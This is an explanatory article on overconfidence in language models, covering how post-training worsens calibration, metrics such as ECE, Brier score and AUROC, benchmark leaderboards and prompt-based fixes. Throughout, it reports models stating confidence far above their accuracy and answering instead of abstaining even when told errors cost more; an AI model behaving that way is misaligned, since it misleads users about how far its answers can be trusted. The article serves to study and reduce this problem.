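# Reducing overconfidence in language models: prompts, calibration training, external checks and debate scoring

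## What overconfidence is and why post-training produces it

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A user can ask an assistant how sure it is of an answer. The model's stated confidence is the probability it gives, in a number or in words, that its answer is right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model is overconfident if its average stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right, and the difference between the two is the amount of overconfidence.

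A drawing game shows how far a chatbot's confidence can exceed its accuracy. Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had people and four chatbots guess the subjects of 20 hand-drawn sketches per game and estimate their scores before and after. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that Google's Gemini expected to get about 10 right, averaged 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.4. That later estimate implies 72% confidence per sketch, about 67 points above its success rate of under 5%. The human players also overestimated themselves, but they lowered their estimates after playing. Gemini was the extreme case (ChatGPT-4 recognised 12.5 of 20 sketches), and all the chatbots in the study are now old.

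Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

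Overconfidence does harm because people and programs use a model's confidence to decide what to do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one of them signals doubt when it is wrong, its users know which answers to check, while users of the other can't tell its errors from its correct answers. Their examples of such unflagged errors are invented court decisions and wrong drug dosages, given to people who cannot spot them. In software, an agent (a model that takes actions as well as answering) may pass its output to another model, and confidence is the signal for whether to act, ask the user or stop. An overconfident mistake early in the chain becomes an input to every later step.

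A model's ordinary wording is a weak guide to whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, without asking for confidence estimates. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers also posed each question with its key reference removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification a third of the time. When they answered anyway, their error rate was 52%, up from 39% on the full questions, and they hedged their wrong answers about as rarely as before.

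### Ways to read a model's confidence

At every step, a model computes a probability for each token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the model's confidence from the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". For a longer answer, they usually multiply the probabilities of its tokens and correct for length, since otherwise every long answer would look doubtful. The result depends on the exact wording, so two answers that state the same fact can get different scores. Users also often lack access to these probabilities. For example, the service Sadi and colleagues used to run their models returned empty probability fields on every call.

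In a second method, P(True), the researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is right, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "true". The third is to have the model write its confidence as a percentage or as a phrase from a scale of "very low" to "very high". This works with any model and needs no access to its internals, but the result shifts with the phrasing of the request.

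Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated written percentages, or the reverse. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless we know which of these readings it refers to. Users and other programs usually receive only the written text.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers make an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which yields a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. It usually starts with instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Training on human preferences often follows. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer either trains the model directly on those comparisons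 or first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores each one, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and similar tasks, the score is usually a correctness-only reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of the stated confidence.

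Pre-training tends to produce good calibration as a by-product. Its objective penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. If a model systematically put too much probability on some class of continuations, scaling those probabilities down would lower the penalty, so training reduces the excess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives this argument formally and reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

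A calibrated base model still makes many errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that it has barely seen. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training therefore starts with a model that makes errors but whose token probabilities indicate fairly well how likely it is to be wrong.

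### How much post-training changes

The cleanest comparison is in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). The researchers tested six open-weight models, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. Earlier work had tested tuned models only in chat format, with markup that divides the text into user and assistant turns, so nobody could tell whether the tuning or the format caused the overconfidence. To separate the two, they ran each tuned model with and without the chat format.

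Their main measure was expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups predictions by confidence, then averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting by group size. The table gives ECE in percentage points, with confidence read from token probabilities.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
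| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.64 | 11.76 | 16.66 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.72 | 7.96 | 10.87 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4.25 | 23.95 | 24.15 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 3.97 | 11.34 | 13.73 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.19 | 38.35 | 42.14 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10.28 | 22.26 | 24.53 |

On average, instruction tuning added 13.1 points and the chat format another 2.7. Part of the format's effect is that models rate an answer more highly when the chat presents it as their own. The effect of tuning varied widely. It added about 2 points for the large Llama and 32 for the small Gemma, and within each family the increase was smaller for the larger model. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the added overconfidence.

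Base models' good calibration does not extend to the percentages they write. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models rate each of four options with a percentage, the base versions had an average ECE of about 39 points and the tuned versions in chat format about 61. With P(True), the averages were about 10 and 29. Post-training made every measure worse, but the written percentages were already poor, so undoing post-training would not give users numbers they could trust.

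ECE does not show whether confidence is too high or too low. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for overconfidence by counting near-certain errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Over some 22,000 factual questions, these errors were 10 to 35 times more common after post-training in all five pairs of models they tested. They then followed Llama 3.1 8B through the stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. Near-certain errors rose from 0.28% of all answers for the base model to 1.16% after supervised tuning, 2.79% after preference tuning and 3.83% after reinforcement learning.

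Near-certain right answers also increased, from 6.5% to 24.6%, but the share of near-certain answers that were wrong still rose from about 4% in the base model to about 13% in the finished one. A calibrated model should be wrong at most 5% of the time when its confidence is 95% or more, so only the base model meets this standard. The paper's accuracy tables contradict each other (post-training lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy in one and raises it in another), which is a reason to rely on the trend more than on the exact multiples.

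It is less clear whether supervised tuning always harms calibration. *BaseCal* (2026) reports that earlier studies found overconfidence after both instruction tuning and training on human preferences. But in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised tuning restored good calibration in a small Qwen3 model after reinforcement learning had degraded it. These results may be compatible, because the successful tuning used the same tasks as the test, along with exercises in judging answers, whereas Tülu's examples were a general mixture. The content of the training examples probably matters more than the choice of method.

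### Why guessing costs nothing

One cause of overconfidence is that reward models built from human preferences favor confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that they inherit this bias from people. The correctness-only reward doesn't depend on human preferences, but it also encourages guessing. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 on average, while abstaining (declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know") earns 0. Guessing earns more at any probability above zero, and the reward is the same whether the model calls its guess a hunch or a certainty.

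Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a correctness-only reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy on that task rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But on six sets of questions that differed from the training questions in subject or form, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

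On HotpotQA, training made the model right more often without making its confidence any more informative. A model that gave 100% confidence for every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate, here 0.37, and an AUROC of 0.50. The researchers found these same values. The out-of-domain figures fit the same pattern.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extends the point from rewards to the tests developers use to choose between models. It compares a model to a student taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question about someone's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring and "I don't know" has none. If a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for both errors and abstentions, abstaining can never be the best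 choice, because some answer always has a positive chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. Such scoring hides differences in error rates, as they show with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had the higher accuracy, with 20.6% of questions answered correctly against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

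Nearly all these tests clearly favour guessing, but it is less clear how much of the overconfidence in today's models this explains. If models guessed only because of the scoring rules, changing the rules should stop them. The models did adapt when the questions stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point per error. GPT-5's score under that rule rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But under rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points, all four frontier models in the experiment scored below zero, less than they would have earned by never answering, so they misjudged their chances of being right even when told the penalty for an error.

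The argument also explains why a model answers rather than abstains better than it explains the confidence the model states. An accuracy test gives a guess the same score whether the model writes "10% sure" or "99% sure", so it rewards neither higher stated confidence nor honest estimates. The inflated confidence must come from somewhere else, such as the preference for confident wording or habits already present in the base model, and the usual scoring does not correct it. Developers seldom measure calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

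A developer can reduce overconfidence at several stages. Rewording the prompt, or telling the model to look for reasons its answer is wrong, changes only the model's input. Training with a reward that takes stated confidence into account, or that penalises errors more than abstentions, changes the weights. External checks act on the confidence score the model outputs, for instance by adjusting it with a function fitted on questions with known answers. When models debate one another, the organiser can change the rules so that a debater loses points for confidence it cannot justify or sees how confident its opponent is.

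## Measuring overconfidence before choosing a fix

A fix can lower the confidence a model states without making that confidence more useful. To tell whether the fix helped, a developer needs to measure the model before and after, using the same questions and method.

### Collecting graded answers

The questions should resemble those the model will get in use, because calibration can improve on one kind of question while it worsens on others. This happened when Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA.

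Well-known benchmarks can exaggerate overconfidence because their makers often select questions that models get wrong. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If a benchmark includes only the 20 questions the model got wrong, the model scores 0% and looks 80 points overconfident. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, has this problem. Human reviewers considered only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions. The distortion is largest for the models used as the filter, and it affects later models only to the extent that they make the same mistakes.

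The wording of the prompt must also stay fixed, because it can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. The research organisation Epoch AI runs *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google compiled. When Epoch posed the questions alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began adding a note that calls the test a guessing game with no penalty for errors, a wording it chose after trying nine candidates on 12 models. Among the models it tested again, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. A developer who changed the prompt between two measurements could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of a fix.

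The developer then grades each answer as right, wrong or declined. Declined questions usually have no confidence to score, so the developer leaves them out of the calibration measures and reports how many there were. Without that number, a model that answers only easy questions may look better than it is.

The grader is often another model. Scale Labs uses OpenAI's o3-mini to compare each answer with the answer key, and warns that a different judge or grading prompt could change the results slightly. The key can also be wrong. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Errors in the key make models look more overconfident than they are. If 10% of a key is wrong, a model that is always right and always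 certain looks overconfident by 10 percentage points.

### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 20 right. In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, q is the model's stated confidence in an answer (as a fraction), a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, and Σ means a sum.

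The simplest of the four measures is overconfidence:

Overconfidence = (Σ q)/N − (Σ a)/N

Suppose a model is 90% confident in 60% of its answers and 60% confident in the other 40%. Its average confidence is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. If it gets 62% of the answers right, it is overconfident by 16 points. The gap between average confidence and accuracy shows the direction of the error, but too much confidence on some answers can cancel out too little on others.

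ECE prevents some of that cancelling because it takes the gap in each group of answers, or bin, separately:

ECE = Σ over bins of (answers in bin/N) × |average confidence in bin − share right in bin|

With one bin for each confidence level, the gaps are 20 and 10 points, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16. This matches the overconfidence figure because the model is too confident in both bins.

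The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (q − a)²

Each right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 25.4, which gives a Brier score of 0.254. A model that assigned 50% confidence to every answer would score 0.25, so this model's confidence numbers are slightly worse than no information if users take them at face value.

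The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The model's confidence affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p. The logarithmic score, which is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper. But a single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes it infinite, so the Brier score is easier to report.

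AUROC, the measure of discrimination, compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs)/(all pairs)

There are 62 × 38 = 2,356 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 42 × 20 = 840 of them, and 1,156 are ties. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is (840 + 578)/2,356, or about 0.60.

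### A shift in confidence or a gain in information

Suppose the developer now lowers the two confidence levels to 70% and 50%, the share of answers at each level that were right. ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.226. AUROC stays at 0.60 because it depends only on the order of the confidence levels, which hasn't changed. Users now know to expect 18 errors among the 60 higher-confidence answers, but they still can't tell which of those answers are wrong.

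This is a shift because each new number depends only on the old one, so the model's confidence contains no new information about which answers are right. The size of the shift can vary by confidence level, and here it is 20 points at one and 10 at the other. With a gain in information, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than before. For example, the model might still give 60 answers at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%, but get 48 right in the first group and 14 in the second. Accuracy, overconfidence and ECE would be the same as at the start, but AUROC would rise to 0.73.

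| Case (62 of 100 answers right in each) | Overconfidence (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 90% and 60% | 16 | 0.16 | 0.254 | 0.60 |
| Shift to 70% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.226 | 0.60 |
| Every answer at 62% | 0 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.50 |
| Better sorting, still at 90% and 60% | 16 | 0.16 | 0.218 | 0.73 |
| Better sorting, with a shift to 80% and 35% | 0 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.73 |

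The Brier score improves in both cases, but AUROC shows which of the two a fix has produced. Another test is to compare how far confidence fell on right and wrong answers. In the example, the shift lowers confidence by an average of 16.8 points on right answers and 14.7 on wrong ones, so it does not single out the errors. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for coding agents.

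The developer should also compare the fix with recalibration, which adjusts the original confidence numbers using a function fitted on other questions. If recalibration does as well on every measure, the fix adds nothing beyond what this simple adjustment achieves. The comparison should include accuracy, because a fix may change the model's answers as well as its confidence.

In practice, a confidence estimate can do well on one kind of measure and poorly on the other. Damani and colleagues tried several ways of estimating confidence for a model that got 63% of HotpotQA questions right. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.72. The probe was better on ECE, but its Brier score of 0.24 was slightly worse than the score of about 0.23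 that stating 63% for every answer would get. The token probabilities were far too high, but they were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and recalibration could lower them.

### How the measurements mislead

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose that 36 of the 40 answers at 60% confidence had been right, instead of 20. Accuracy would be 78%, the same as average confidence, so a single bin would give an ECE of 0. Two bins would give 0.24, because the model would be underconfident in the 60% group and overconfident in the other. Its AUROC would be about 0.36, worse than chance. Developers should therefore use the same bins before and after a fix, and check that the result holds with other bins.

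ECE is also not a proper scoring rule, so a developer who optimises it alone may end up with a model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as in the table's third row.

A low success rate makes any method that lowers confidence look better than it is. If a model states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 20% of them, halving its confidence to 35% cuts ECE from 0.50 to 0.15, although the model is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. On easier tasks, with an 80% success rate, the same change would raise ECE from 0.10 to 0.45. A fix tested only on hard questions can therefore make the model underconfident in ordinary use, which testing on easy questions as well would reveal.

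Small samples leave wide margins of error. In the worked example, the 95% confidence interval for overconfidence runs from about 7 to 25 points, and the one for AUROC from about 0.50 to 0.70. Kaddour and colleagues tested 100 coding tasks and found an AUROC of 0.62, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.75. With 1,000 answers, the intervals would be about a third as wide. Small samples also bias ECE upwards, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 60 answers at 70% and 40 at 50% would have an average ECE of about 0.05 on a test of 100 questions. The shifted model's ECE is exactly 0 only because the developer chose the new confidence levels after seeing the results. A fair test needs new questions, and a small one would bias this model's ECE upwards too.

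A model can give good confidence numbers and still make bad decisions about when to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 2 and abstaining earns 0. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. A model with the calibrated levels of 70% and 50% should answer the first group and decline the second, which would earn it 42 − 36 = 6 points. If it answers everything, it gets 62 − 76 = −14. All four measures are the same either way, because they use only the stated numbers. To test the decision, the developer has to tell the model the penalty and count how often it answers when its stated confidence is below the threshold.

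### A check that needs no answer key

Some tasks, such as judging a debate, may have no agreed right answer to grade against. If a contest has exactly one winner, though, the developer can measure the two sides' combined overconfidence without knowing who won, by asking each side for its probability of winning and adding the two numbers. A calibrated contestant's average estimate equals the share of contests it wins, and the two sides' shares must sum to 100%. If two debating models' estimates average 75% each, the sum is 150%, so their combined overconfidence is 50 percentage points.

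The rule applies to averages over many contests. In a single contest, two calibrated debaters may have different information, so their estimates can reasonably sum to more or less than 100%. The rule also holds only if draws are impossible, or if the developer counts each draw as half a win for each debater and tells them so.

A sum well above 100% proves that at least one side is overconfident, but a sum of 100% doesn't prove that either is calibrated. One side might say 80% and the other 20% when each wins half the time. The check also doesn't measure discrimination. If both sides say 50% every time, they pass, but their estimates don't help predict the winner.

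### Where the leading models stand in late 2026

Of the three main public benchmarks in this area, only Humanity's Last Exam collects models' stated confidence. Scale Labs' leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, calculated by squaring the gap in each bin, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. In the worked example, the root-mean-square error would be 16.7 points, compared with an ECE of 16.

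The most accurate model on the leaderboard gets 54.8% of the questions right and has a calibration error of 39 points. The next two are almost equal in accuracy, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20, the lowest on the leaderboard, and 51. Claude Sonnet 5.5 follows at 46.1%, with no calibration error listed. Among older models, Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.4% right with an error of 46, and Kimi K2.5 got 24.4% right with an error of 67. When the exam first appeared, models typically got less than 10% right and had errors above 80.

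Much of this improvement could come from accuracy alone. A model that always says 94% has a calibration error of 84 points if it is right 10% of the time and 39 if it is right 55% of the time. So the leader's results are consistent with a model that is nearly always close to certain. The model with an error of 20 can't be like that, since its average confidence is at most about 67%. The exam's selection of hard questions and the mistakes in its answer key probably inflate all of these errors somewhat. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a corrected edition of the exam, which should reduce the inflation from mistakes in the key.

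SimpleQA Verified does not ask models for their confidence, but its grading separates wrong answers from declined ones. Google combines the two into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This score still rewards a good deal of guessing. If the model in the worked example answered only its 60 higher-confidence questions, it would score 0.525. If it also answered the other 40, where it is right half the time, it would score 0.62. Epoch reports plain accuracy, and its new prompt removes nearly all abstentions, so its current results don't show whether models would decline questions they would otherwise get wrong. Accuracy itself has improved, with Google DeepMind (2025) reporting a rise from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

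Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* provides the most informative current results on how often models give wrong answers instead of abstaining. It tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives 0 for declining. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0. The October 2026 revision made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy, and it lowered most models' scores, so the improvement since launch is real.

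The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right. The figures above imply a rate of more than half for Fable 5.2, so when it doesn't answer correctly, it is more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, but neither has one of the top three net scores. The third-highest score is 64, so each Gemini model can be right on at most about 66% of the questions. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, Fable 5.2's score would drop from 67 to about 43.

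A model can have a low hallucination rate because it declines to answer nearly every question. A model that never answered would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On an earlier version of the board, Artificial Analysis listed a one-billion-parameter model in first place, at 1%.

Several models released in 2026 abstain less often when uncertain than their predecessors did. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score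 did not change. Anthropic describes the same tradeoff in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score.

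## What changing the prompt can and cannot do

The prompt is the cheapest thing to change, because it needs no training and no access to the model's internals. A developer can ask for confidence in a different way, show the model how its past estimates turned out, or tell it what an error costs. (Asking it to argue against its own answer is another kind of prompt, which the next section covers.)

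### Asking for confidence in words

According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' summary, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that assistants' written confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But Xiong and colleagues (2024) then showed that written confidence was still too high, perhaps because models imitate how people express confidence.

Later results suggest that the details of the request matter little. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini for its confidence on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They tried four wordings and four scales, such as 0 to 1 and 0 to 20. The model got about 62% of the questions wrong, and its ECE stayed at about 0.4 throughout. Token probabilities did about as badly, so this test showed almost none of the advantage Tian and colleagues reported.

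### Ownership bias

Who appears to have given the answer matters much more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer higher when the chat shows it as their own than when it shows the same answer as the user's. The researchers call this ownership bias.

To measure it, they put each of the four options for each MMLU question into two versions of a chat: one where the option was the assistant's reply to the question, and one where the user's message contained both the question and the option. They then asked for confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a phrase that they converted to a number. The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

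| Way of asking | Confidence, six open-weight models | ECE, six open-weight models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 | +9.8 | +7.6 | +7.7 |
| Percentage | +18.1 | +17.9 | +11.2 | +8.7 |
| Phrase | +26.8 | +26.1 | +22.2 | +11.3 |

The bias varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model and under 2 points for the larger Llama. The bias also appeared, though it was usually smaller, on grade-school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without answer options.

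Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would produce the opposite bias by raising the ratings of the user's answers. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it.

Their fix uses the bias. After the model answers the question as usual, the developer's software puts the question and answer into a user message and prompts the model to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. This requires one extra call to the model.

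Presenting the options as the user's answers still leaves a lot of overconfidence. Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should sum to 100%. The sums ranged from about 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from about 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

The gain may also be smaller in ordinary use. Three quarters of the rated options were wrong, and on such a set almost anything that lowers confidence improves ECE. The model would not have chosen most of the answers presented as its own. The percentage prompts also differed in wording, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may explain part of that gap. The researchers did not report AUROC, so it is unclear how much the fix helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. It may help, since the bias in their plots was most visible on wrong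 options, which often got a rating near zero as the user's answer and up to 60% as the model's own. A developer can test this by having the model rate its real answers both ways and comparing AUROC.

### Showing the model its own record

A model that answers one question at a time gets no feedback on its earlier estimates. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, supply that feedback in the prompt. The model first plays a game of 50 four-option questions about common misconceptions. For each one it gives an answer and a confidence c between 25% and 99%, and receives a score:

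Right answer: 30 × log₂(4c)

Wrong answer: 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3)

A model that states 25% confidence, which is a pure guess, scores 0 whether it is right or wrong. At 90%, it gains 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. At 99%, it gains 60 or loses 187. This is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best average score by stating its actual chance of being right. For example, a model with a 70% chance of being right gains about 19 points on average if it says 70%, but loses about 14 if it says 99%.

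The software then writes a record of the game that lists, for every round, the model's answer, its confidence, the right answer and the score, along with running averages and a label such as "OVERCONFIDENT". The record goes before each new question, and the instruction "Let's think step by step" goes after it.

Fang and colleagues tested four models on academic, trivia and mathematics questions. Average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130, which looks like a large success for the record. But they also tested the two parts of the prompt separately:

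| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step instruction only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both (REHEARSE) | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

The step-by-step instruction alone gives about 80% of the improvement in ECE, mostly by making the models more accurate. On grade-school mathematics, the full method raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy from 30% to 95% and cut its ECE from 0.69 to 0.01.

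Current models usually reason before they answer, so the results for the study's two reasoning models are a better guide to what the method would do now. In both models, the record slightly lowered calibration error but made confidence slightly worse at picking out errors. For o3-mini, ECE fell from 0.101 to 0.087 and AUROC from 0.720 to 0.684, while accuracy did not change. For gpt-oss-20B, ECE fell from 0.159 to 0.139 and AUROC from 0.721 to 0.701.

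The record seems to work more as a description of the model's habits than as an incentive. In a smaller test on two of the models, the researchers replaced the scoring rule with one that adds c − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. This rule isn't proper, although they describe it as such. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score is (2p − 1)(c − 0.25), so claiming 99% maximizes it whenever p is above one half. Yet the average ECE differed by only 0.011 between the two rules. Ten rounds also worked about as well as 50, and 100 rounds made one model worse on academic questions.

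The method needs questions with known answers because the software has to score the game. A developer with 50 such questions could use them for recalibration instead, but the study did not compare the two approaches.

### When answering pays

A prompt can also announce what an error costs and let the model decline. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect p − λ(1 − p) points from answering. This is at least 0 when

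p ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, about 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and about 0.99 for a penalty of 100. A model that used this rule would decline more questions as the penalty rose.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a test called RiskEval to see whether models do this. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). The prompt stated the scoring rule, with penalties from 0.1 to 100, but not the threshold. It asked for either an answer with a confidence or the word "ABSTAIN".

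The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence did not change either. A second version of the prompt, which told them to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they were not confident enough, made almost no difference.

The researchers then decided for the models when to abstain. They kept an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold, and otherwise counted it as an abstention. They divided each score by 1 + λ to compare penalties of different sizes. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 and above, this rule raised the average score over the ten models from about −0.73 to −0.19, recovering about three quarters of the loss. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

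Every model still scored below zero on that exam, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. The rule is limited by the accuracy of the confidence it uses, since a wrong answer stated with 95% confidence passes a threshold of 91%. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were much better calibrated, nine of the ten had a positive average score over all penalties with the rule.

These results reflect two different failures. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam averaged only 51%, but it answered anyway, and at high penalties its decisions matched its stated confidence on just 19% of the questions. Qwen3-Next-Thinking's decisions to answer were often right, or nearly so, given its stated confidence, but that confidence averaged 94%, which was far too high. An external threshold fixes the first failure, while the second requires better confidence estimates.

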